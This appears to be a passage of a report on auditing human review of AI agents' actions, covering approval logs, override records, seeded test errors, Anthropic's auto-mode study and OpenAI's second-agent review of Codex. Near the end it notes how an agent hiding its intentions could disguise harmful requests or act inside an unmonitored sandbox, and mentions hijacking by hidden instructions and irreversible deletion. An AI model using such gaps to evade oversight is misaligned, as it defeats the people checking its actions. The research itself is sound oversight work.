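The most direct way to check a log is to have someone watch the work and write down the times. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* did this during 101 medical visits and compared the observers' times with those in the audit log. The average differences were small, but for physicians logging in and out, the differences varied a lot between visits, with a standard deviation more than six times their average. The log is therefore more reliable for averages over many visits than for the exact timing of one.

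The log contained every login and logout the researchers needed, while the observers recorded the physician's login in 76 of the 101 visits and the logout in 72.

These results support using logs to establish when someone was using a system. They provide little evidence of whether the person read what was on the screen, which an observer in the room can't easily see either.

Such checks are also rare. Only eight of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed reported validating their measures. Several of the eight compared the log with people's own reports, and only one with screen recordings. Rule and colleagues also mention a comparison of Cerner's measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians, but its results had not been published.

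### Coverage and dwell time for the supplier payment

Coverage and dwell time have simple formulas. If *E* is the evidence set and *O* is the set of items the reviewer opened before deciding, then

coverage = (number of items in both *O* and *E*) ÷ (number of items in *E*)

A reviewer may open the same item several times, so for dwell time the software adds up the separate periods:

dwell time = (*c*₁ − *o*₁) + (*c*₂ − *o*₂) + …

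Here *o*₁ is when the reviewer first opened the item and *c*₁ is when they closed it. If the item is still open when the reviewer decides, *c*₁ is the time of the decision.

An invented log for the supplier payment could look like this:

```
14:01:40  prompt displayed
14:01:45  invoice opened
14:02:10  invoice closed
14:02:12  payment_history opened
14:02:24  payment_history closed
14:02:26  invoice opened
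14:02:37  decision: approve
```

The reviewer opened the invoice and the payment history but not the contract or the change request, so coverage is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The dwell time is 36 seconds for the invoice (25 + 11), 12 seconds for the payment history, and zero for the other two documents.

A reviewer who had opened only the contract and the change request would also have 50% coverage, but would have seen the document most likely to reveal the fraud. A log should therefore list the documents opened as well as the percentage. Counting pages instead of documents can make the figure more misleading. If the contract has 40 pages and the other three documents have four pages between them, a reviewer who opens only the contract has 91% coverage.

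Researchers who study how people work with automated systems have used a measure like coverage for years. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), asked engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis, which the students could check against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, and their verification score is the share of those readings that the student checked, from 0 to 1.

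On average, students checked about 60% of the necessary readings for the first nine faults, when the aid was right. At the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. Those who caught the error had checked 89% of the necessary readings during the earlier faults, and those who missed it had checked 49%. The experiment was small, with 23 students in the analysis, and we need evidence from other settings to know whether more complete inspections catch more errors in real work.

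Two features of the simulation made the score unusually trustworthy. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, and the researchers knew exactly which readings were relevant. An approval screen can copy the first feature by making reviewers click to see each document, although that slows down honest reviewers too. The second is harder to copy because, while a company can list the documents needed to approve a supplier payment, a reviewer of a software change might need to look at almost any file in the program.

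### Eyeball Time at Meta

Meta uses viewing time to watch for careless reviews across all its engineers. Every set of code changes, called a "diff", must be reviewed by another engineer. In early 2021, Meta found that half of all diffs waited no more than a few hours for reviewers, but the slowest quarter took much longer. Engineers whose slowest reviews took longer were less satisfied, so Meta set out to reduce the waiting time.

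A speed target can encourage people to approve code without reading it, so Meta paired the target with a second measure called Eyeball Time, the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff. Meta expected Eyeball Time to fall if more reviewers approved without reading. Despite the name, Meta does not describe any eye tracking. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Meta staff and academics, defines its measure of viewing time as time spent on the diff's review page.

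Meta reported that an automatic reminder reduced the average waiting time by 7% and the share of diffs that waited more than three days by 12%, but it didn't report Eyeball Time figures for this change. Rigby and colleagues do report on viewing time in a later experiment with 12,500 engineers. When an engineer asked a whole team for a review, the software assigned the diff to one of three suggested people, chosen at random. Waiting time fell by 11.6%, with no statistically significant change in viewing time. They don't give the size of any change, so viewing time may have dropped slightly.

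Viewing time is more reliable for comparing groups in this kind of experiment than for judging one person. Some engineers leave a page open while they get coffee, but because Meta assigned engineers to the two groups at random, this should inflate the times in both groups about equally. When a manager compares two reviewers, one of them may leave pages open more often, which would distort the comparison.

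Viewing time can still help flag individual reviews if the analyst accounts for the size of the task. Rigby and colleagues note that a code review tool from SmartBear has tracked viewing time since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked at a change too briefly for its size. Ten seconds may be enough to review a corrected spelling mistake but not 500 new lines of code.

### Why an unopened file reveals more than an opened one

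If a change request exists only in the approval system, a reviewer has to open it there to examine it. So if a complete log doesn't show that the reviewer opened the request, they didn't examine it. The log can't prove that a reviewer did examine a request, because people can open one without reading it.

Suppose 100 reviewers each handle a payment like this one. Sixty examine the change request, 20 open it and close it without reading, and 20 never open it. The log shows 80 openings, of which 60 (75%) were real examinations. It also shows which 20 reviewers never opened the request, and none of them examined it.

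The proof depends on the log being complete. If six of the 60 careful reviewers read a printed copy instead, the log would show 26 reviewers who never opened the document, and an auditor who accused them all of negligence would be wrong about six (23%). And if reviewers opened every document because they knew about the log, an auditor would learn nothing from seeing that a document had been opened.

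Someone can open all the relevant information and still miss the problem, as an experiment in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) shows. In the experiment, 88 engineering students used a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students accepted it. Five of the 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the error.

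The researchers stopped the simulation immediately and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five could not recall it correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although the reading they had opened was much too low. The fifth remembered the contradictory readings but could not clearly explain why they had accepted the diagnosis anyway. An interaction log would have recorded full coverage for all five. Eye tracking would have shown whether they had looked at the right number, but not whether they had understood it.

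Likewise, a very short approval time can rule out a proper review, but a long one doesn't prove that one took place, because it may include a phone call or a coffee break. Even a two-second approval rules out a proper review only if the reviewer had not studied the evidence earlier. Someone who reads the documents for ten payments in the morning and approves all ten after lunch will make ten very fast decisions. The software should therefore count all the time a reviewer spent on the evidence, including any before the approval prompt appeared.

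The limit for "too fast" should also be low. A skilled reviewer might need only a few seconds to spot an unfamiliar sender's address, so ten seconds on the change request doesn't prove neglect. A company could set the limit at the shortest time in which reading is physically possible, and treat somewhat longer times only as a reason to ask questions.

### Where interaction logs go wrong

Even an accurate record of clicks and times can give the wrong impression of a review. Huilgol and colleagues warn that a log can overstate use when a doctor leaves a session open to see a patient, and understate it when the doctor has several windows open at once. Approvals of an agent's actions would have the same problems and some others:

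| What the reviewer did | What the log may show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Left a document open in a tab and went to lunch | An hour of dwell time | Overstates the review |
| Read a long page without touching the mouse | A few seconds of active use | Understates the review |
| Compared two documents on two screens | Time for only the active window | Understates the review |
| Printed or downloaded the contract | One brief opening | Understates the review |
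| Read the change request in their own email | No opening | Understates the review |
| Already knew the contract well | No opening | Understates what the reviewer knew |
| Let a colleague use their login | The colleague's activity under the reviewer's name | Credits the wrong person |

Better software can fix some of these errors. It can stop counting time when the document is hidden or the computer locks, and it can record printing and downloads. If a second screen is connected, it can count every visible document instead of only the active one. But it can't record what the reviewer already knew or learned by phone. The company will learn of those only if the reviewer mentions them, for example in a short note next to the decision.

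## The case for recording objections, changes and reasons

A reviewer who phones a supplier and then writes "called the number in the contract, they never asked for a new account" has recorded a check that no interaction log could capture. People who want to log judgement itself would collect more entries like this, covering the questions reviewers ask, the evidence they request, the changes they make, and the proposals they reject or decline to judge, along with their reasons. Some would also record what reviewers thought before seeing the agent's proposal.

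The best argument for recording objections, changes and reasons is that people can rarely make an accurate, specific objection without understanding what they are objecting to. A reviewer who writes that the sender's address has one letter too many has almost certainly read the address and compared it with the real one. An objection like this is evidence that the reviewer understood and weighed the document. Clicks and viewing times don't provide that evidence, because anyone can open a change request and close it again without reading it. The team that runs the agent can also learn from the objection what went wrong, and anyone with access to the documents can check it.

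A log that keeps only the final vote can make an approval with objections look like one without reservations. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) covers 34 recorded code reviews, 26 of which ended in a positive vote. Reviewers often voted in favour despite having written comments they wanted the author to address. Many said that their teams trust authors to deal with such comments without a second review.

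### The override record in the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, by Shahid, Suttie and Black of the company Brightbeam AI (2026), proposes a standard format for recording such decisions. CHAP is a set of rules for how people and agents exchange tasks, drafts and decisions, and the software adds every accepted message to an append-only log. A reviewer can approve, reject, abstain, pass the case to someone else, or override. In CHAP, to override is to approve a changed version of the agent's work, whereas the term usually covers any decision to reject or change what a system proposed.

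In the sample override record, an agent has drafted a reply to a customer about a damaged order. A reviewer called Alice replaces one paragraph with a more sympathetic one and adds another. These are the main fields of the record:

| Field | What it contains in the example |
|---|---|
| Base version | The hash of the agent's draft |
| Diff | A list of Alice's edits, each with its type ("replace" or "add"), its position and the new text |
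| Result | The final reply |
| Reviewer | Alice's identifier |
| Rationale | "Tone was too procedural for an eight-year customer with repeated failures." |
| intent_preserved | "True", meaning that Alice reworded the agent's decision but did not replace it |

The record also contains the time, some tags for later searches, and references to the company policies that apply.

An auditor can check the base version, the diff and the result against each other by applying the listed edits to the agent's draft and confirming that they produce exactly the final reply. This works only if the company also keeps the draft, because an auditor can't recover the text from a hash. The "replace" edit in the example contains only Alice's new paragraph, so without the draft an auditor could not see which words she removed.

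The intent_preserved flag separates edits that only reword an output from edits that change the decision, which otherwise look the same in a log. In another of CHAP's examples, a junior lawyer approves a contract that caps a party's liability at 12 months of fees. A partner raises the cap to 24 months and sets the flag to "false", because this is a different decision. Better templates may help if reviewers mostly reword an agent's output, since its decisions are good but its wording is poor. If reviewers mostly replace its decisions, the agent may be working from an unclear policy or with too little information.

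However, the flag depends on the reviewer's opinion, and CHAP does not define where rewording ends. In the damaged-order example, Alice adds a paragraph telling the customer that she has requested a goodwill credit. That could easily count as a new decision, yet the flag is "true". A company that wanted to compare agents by this flag would need to give its reviewers a written rule with examples.

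CHAP is still a draft, at version 0.2, with two working implementations. Shahid and colleagues list empirical evaluation as future work and report no data on whether these records lead to better decisions. They also state that the protocol does not defend against "a human who approves without reading the artefact".

### Abstentions and timeouts

A reviewer abstains when they decide they can't judge a payment. If the reviewer is at lunch and the deadline passes, the request times out. A simple log may show "no decision" in both cases, but the company should respond to them differently. After a timeout, it can send a reminder or find another reviewer. If someone abstained because they had no access to the contract, a reminder won't help, and the next reviewer may have the same problem.

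CHAP records an abstention as a separate event, with a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on the person's authority. In its main example an agent abstains, but human reviewers can too. Shahid and colleagues suggest tracking how often this happens, since many abstentions may mean that information is missing or a policy is unclear.

The difference matters even more when the software acts without a reply. CHAP lets an agent ask a person a short question with a deadline and a default answer, which applies if nobody replies in time. In one example, a chatbot asks the personnel department whether parental leave works the same way for adoptions, with the cautious default of deciding case by case. If the default for supplier payments were "approve", the agent would send the money when nobody replied, and a log that didn't distinguish defaults from replies would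 record this as a person's approval.

Reviewers also need the option to abstain, or their approvals won't mean much. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse has to guess when evidence is missing, and the log will record that guess as a judgement.

### A supplier payment on hold

Suppose the reviewer of the supplier payment had held it back instead of approving it. In CHAP's terms this is an override, because the reviewer changes the agent's proposal from "pay" to "hold". With invented values and plainer field names, the record could look like this:

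```
time            2026-11-18T14:06:12Z
reviewer        reviewer@example.com
base_version    7be0...41aa
change          action: "pay now" -> "hold"
change          new condition: "supplier confirms account by phone"
result          Hold 18,400.00 EUR for invoice 2093 until the supplier
                confirms account XX12 3456 7890 4471 by phone.
same_decision   no
reason          The request to change the account came from an address
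                that this supplier has never used before.
requested       The supplier's last three emails
next_step       Call the number in the contract by 19 November.
```

The last two fields are additions to CHAP's override record. They show what the reviewer wanted to see and what they intended to do next.

An auditor can test the stated reason by comparing the sender's address with the supplier's earlier emails. If the address is new, the reviewer very probably looked at both. A reason such as "looks suspicious" is much weaker evidence because it would fit any payment. The specific reason is still useful evidence if the supplier really had changed banks and the hold was a false alarm. The auditor can see that the reviewer had good grounds for the hold, which someone refusing payments at random could not have supplied.

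The next step is harder to rely on because the reviewer only promised to make the call, and the record doesn't show whether they did.

### Whether doctors did what they said they would

Medicine offers a good test of such promises. Prescribing software warns doctors when a new drug could interact dangerously with one the patient already takes, and many systems ask for a reason when a doctor overrides the warning. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared these reasons with what happened afterwards at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software there required prescribers to select a reason from a list.

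The researchers sampled 496 overrides and judged 338 of them medically appropriate. For those 338, they searched the patients' records for evidence that matched the reason:

| Reason selected | What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The recommended change, or suitable monitoring if the alert named no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
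| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug to have shown this | 63 of 78 (80.8%) |
| Other, with no explanation | A possible reason in the patient's notes | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |

Nearly two thirds of the promises to monitor a patient had no matching test, while most of the prescribers who gave no explanation seem to have had a reason. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because it is easier to find a possible reason in someone's notes than to find one particular test. Even so, an auditor who trusted every stated reason and distrusted every blank field would often have been wrong.

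These figures probably overstate the problem among doctors in general, because Slight and colleagues chose the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Some patients may also have had their tests elsewhere. Still, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor" among the most common reasons for overriding both allergy and interaction alerts. Free text is not always more informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 68% of the reasons typed at two Saudi hospitals were meaningless characters.

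A company can check a reason about existing facts, such as an unfamiliar address, as soon as the reviewer writes it, but somebody has to follow up later on a promise. The Harvard software let prescribers order follow-up tests while overriding the alert, yet most of the promised monitoring didn't happen. Payment software could go further by holding the payment until the reviewer enters the result of the call.

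Asking for reasons can also discourage objections. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written paragraph, a tired reviewer has a motive to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. An approval screen could avoid this by letting reviewers stop an action with one click and explain afterwards.

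### Silent approvals in code review

Most approvals come with no objection to record. A silent approval is one the reviewer gives without any comment, question or change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these became at a software company whose developers adopted AI coding tools. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes to add to a program, and a colleague usually reviews the changes before they are added. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

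The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes a comment that a person wrote:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
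| A silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Silent approvals rose from a little over half of human-reviewed pull requests to about 70%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

This caused no obvious harm. Developers often revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and provide little information about how easy the code is to maintain.

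According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), classic studies found that about 75% of code review comments concerned matters such as readability, naming and structure. Code with confusing names may slow developers down for years without anyone reverting it. The AI reviewers may also have caught some of the errors that people missed. The flat revert rate is therefore compatible with careful silent approvals, but also with careless ones whose harm did not lead to reverts or had not yet appeared.

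*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) investigated how many silent approvals are careless. LGTM stands for "looks good to me", which reviewers often write to approve code. In five large software projects, 64.7% of pull requests had reviews without comments. When the researchers examined a selection by hand, superficial reviews were 3.5 times more frequent among those without comments. Developers also more often added code to these pull requests after approval, so the reviewer had not approved the final version. But the issues that the pull requests were meant to fix were not reopened significantly more often.

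Even if reviews without comments are 3.5 times as likely to be superficial as reviews with comments, most of them could still be sound. For example, if 4% of reviews with comments were superficial, 14% of those without comments would be. Reviews without comments are also difficult to classify, because they give a researcher little evidence.

A developer's blog post, *"LGTM" isn't automatically a bad code review comment* (2024), defends silent approvals. It argues that if the code is fine, reviewers should not write comments just to prove that they looked, because this wastes their time and that of the person who has to respond. Requiring a comment on every approval would also tend to produce standard phrases.

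The main weakness of recording objections and changes is that a careful approval can look the same as a careless one. When the agent's proposal is correct, even a perfect reviewer has nothing to change, so the record doesn't show the work behind the approval.

Objections reveal some of a reviewer's successes, but not their detection rate. A reviewer with 15 confirmed objections caught 100% of the bad actions if they missed none, but only 10% if they missed 135, and the company may never learn about the ones they missed.

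### Recording a judgement before showing the AI's

A reviewer who records their own answer before seeing the AI's proposal can leave evidence of their thinking even when the proposal is correct. The software saves and locks the answer, and only then shows the proposal.

DocuEval, a tool from the Australian research organisation CSIRO, uses language models to assess documents such as grant proposals against set criteria. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) write in *DOCUEVAL* that reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. Reviewers can comment on the AI's results and flag faulty reasoning, and the tool logs this feedback. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate DocuEval on a research paper, but they don't test whether completing an evaluation first makes reviewers more independent.

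According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), public authorities usually show officials the system's assessment first and let them only confirm or modify it, so nobody records the officials' own judgement. The paper's main example is RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The paper cites research in which officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. Without a record of the officials' first judgement, nobody can tell whether they reached the same conclusion independently in most of the other cases or simply accepted the system's answer.

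With one, an analyst can calculate how far the AI moved the reviewer. For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice. If *I* is the reviewer's initial answer, *A* the AI's answer and *F* the reviewer's final answer, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*)

A pathologist might estimate that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. If the AI then estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 55%, the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its answer. The formula can't measure reliance when the two agree from the start, because it would divide by zero.

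In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used initial answers to find errors that final answers alone would have hidden. In their study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but experts also switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, at a rate of about 7%. The advice may not have caused all of these changes, since people don't always give the same estimate twice.

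In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists would defer less to an AI if they answered before seeing its answers. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight had to record their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

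Radiologists who answered first deferred slightly less to the AI, accepting 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. This evidence is weak because there were so few participants. Those who answered first revised only 70 of the 10,560 answers they recorded, or 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

But deferring less did not make them more accurate. Where the researchers were most confident of the right answer, the two groups compared as follows:

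| | Answered first | Saw the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 94% | 96% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 66% | 62% |

Answering first seems to have protected the radiologists a little from bad advice but also reduced the benefit they got from good advice. Across all findings, their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged criminal defendants before seeing wrong AI advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice first. Whether answering first helps therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, which a company introducing an approval step usually doesn't know.

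The effect also came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care, the two groups accepted it almost equally often (65% and 67%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have put more effort into these diagnoses anyway. If so, recording a first judgement might change few decisions about an agent's riskiest actions, though it would still show what the reviewer thought before seeing the proposal.

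Answering first didn't take the radiologists noticeably longer. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image. But a radiologist has to read the X-ray either way, whereas a person who approves an agent's work would often have to redo part of the agent's job to answer first. Nobody would, for example, write their own version of a 500-line software change before looking at the agent's.

The method is more practical when a short answer is enough. For the supplier payment, the software could show the four documents and ask the reviewer which account to pay before it reveals the agent's proposal. But a reviewer in a hurry could copy the number from a fraudulent invoice and match the agent's answer. It would be better to ask how the supplier confirmed the new account, because the reviewer can't copy that answer from the invoice.

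## The case for testing reviewers and asking for fewer approvals

A reviewer's objections don't show how many bad actions the reviewer missed. To find out, a company can mix seeded errors, actions it knows to be bad, in with the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Supporters argue that this is the only way to tell whether review works. Their allies argue that most permission prompts should never reach a person, because someone who answers hundreds a day can't review any of them properly. On this view, tests measure how badly people review under a heavy load, and sending them fewer prompts would fix the problem.

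To test a reviewer of supplier payments, the company could seed an error, such as a copy of an old payment with a forged change request attached. The software shows it like any other prompt, records the answer, and makes no payment even if the reviewer approves it. The share of seeded errors that the reviewer refuses estimates the reviewer's detection rate. The company also has to count refusals of good payments, since a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

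### Fictional bombs in real bags

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration would soon introduce them at security checkpoints. The method, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records every hit and miss.

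Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put fictional threats into 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it was monitoring them. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did better on fictional threats also did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect a real skill.

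But the scores were higher than the results of the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of fictional threats will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. Some fictional threats look wrong, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. The researchers showed 600 images from an airport to 83 professional screeners and estimated that removing the flaws would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered more, because the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower without the images of uncluttered bags, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered one.

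Seeded payments could have similar flaws. The invoice number might not exist in the company's accounts, or the forged email might be cruder than a real criminal's. The most careful reviewers would also phone the supplier about a change request it had never made, so the company would need a way to tell these reviewers about the test before they called.

### Why people miss rare threats

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% just by making targets less frequent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which people missed four times as many threats when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. If fraudulent payments are rare, reviewers may miss them for the same reason. However, several of the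 experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss found this effect only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Reviewers of an agent's actions seldom learn this, so the effect may be weaker for them.

Seeded errors may themselves reduce the problem, because they make bad cases less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Of the ordinary trials, 10% contained a T. When the researchers added 50 trials that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed very rare.

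In a second experiment, people searched for both a T and an O. The more often one of these letters appeared in the extra trials, the more people's search for that letter improved. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that the extra trials drew people's eyes to shapes resembling the letter they had practised on, but didn't make them inspect more of the display. A company that seeded only forged bank details might therefore train its reviewers to spot those without making them better at noticing an inflated price, though searching for letters is very different from checking invoices.

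If the tests improve a reviewer's detection rate, the scores are harder to interpret, because they apply only while the tests continue and only to the kinds of error the tests include. Other methods may work just as well. In the breast-screening study, inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people examine each image.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

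Anthropic reported the largest published test of this kind for AI agents in August 2026, when it made auto mode, its automated check, the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

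The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

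Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with repeated prompts wearing people out. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared.

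The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and developers protecting their own work may well be more careful. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the result in an announcement promoting it. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked, and blocking too many gets in the way of useful work. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people who must constantly click "OK" will not keep an agent safe, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that auto mode had stopped every attempt to hijack its latest models with hidden instructions.

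People do much better when they know what to look for. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them. Players also blocked many safe commands. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

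The threat that players missed most often was a harmless-looking command to analyse the project. A log just above the prompt showed that the command would also send data to an outside server, but 65% of players approved it. The gap between 66% and 13.6% suggests that scores from announced tests with many threats may greatly overstate how well people do in ordinary work. It doesn't measure the effect of knowing about a test, because the game and Anthropic's study used different commands and people.

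### What users do with their own prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. However, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan, because a safe plan can still be the wrong way to build something. The 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

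Many users avoid the prompts, in some cases because there are too many of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports about agents and files and linked 80 of them to actions that ran without a prompt. Some of these users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

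Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These sessions were real work, but the comparison is weaker than the experiment in one respect, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different tasks.

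### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second system's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", even though asking for more approvals seems safer. Each unnecessary prompt uses up attention that the reviewer will need later for a dangerous action.

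Reviewers also have limited time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, replacing a conventional prompt with the full log of events led to far fewer harmful approvals but raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39. At 39 seconds each, 1,000 decisions would take almost 11 hours.

Suppose 10 of these 1,000 actions are bad, and an automated check sends the reviewer 9 of the bad actions and 21 of the good ones. The reviewer now has 30 actions to judge, which takes about 20 minutes. Almost a third of them are bad, so the reviewer is no longer searching for something rare. But the tenth bad action runs without anyone seeing it.

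Whether this is worthwhile depends on how careful the reviewer was before. Let *r* be the share of bad actions that the check passes on, *d*₁ the reviewer's detection rate when they see everything, and *d*₂ their detection rate on the shorter list. Filtering catches more bad actions if

*r* × *d*₂ > *d*₁

If the check finds 89% of the bad actions and the reviewer used to catch 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, filtering is an improvement as long as the reviewer catches more than 15% of the bad actions on the shorter list. A reviewer who already caught 85% would have to catch almost 96% of those on the shorter list to do as well as before. Filtering therefore helps most where reviewers had largely stopped reading, and it could make a careful process worse.

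OpenAI uses a similar method in its coding agent, Codex. Most actions run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can change. A second agent reviews any action that would go beyond it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use:

| Stage | Actions |
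|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the second agent | 720 |
| Approved by the second agent | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. In tests with invented cases, the second agent denied 90.3% of an overeager agent's harmful actions, such as deleting data irreversibly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the method offers no guarantees. An agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the second agent does not monitor.

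Another way to ask for fewer approvals is to have people approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a feature of some existing systems, including the coding agent Devin. In the supplier payments example, a reviewer could sensibly approve the plan "pay all invoices due this week" on Monday, and the forged change request could arrive on Tuesday. So the payment tool would still have to pause for approval when an account number changed.

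### How Meta lets low-risk code skip human review

Meta has gone further than most companies. Its developers each produced 51% more diffs (sets of code changes) per month than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were falling behind. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, a system called RADAR. For most diffs, it works roughly as follows:

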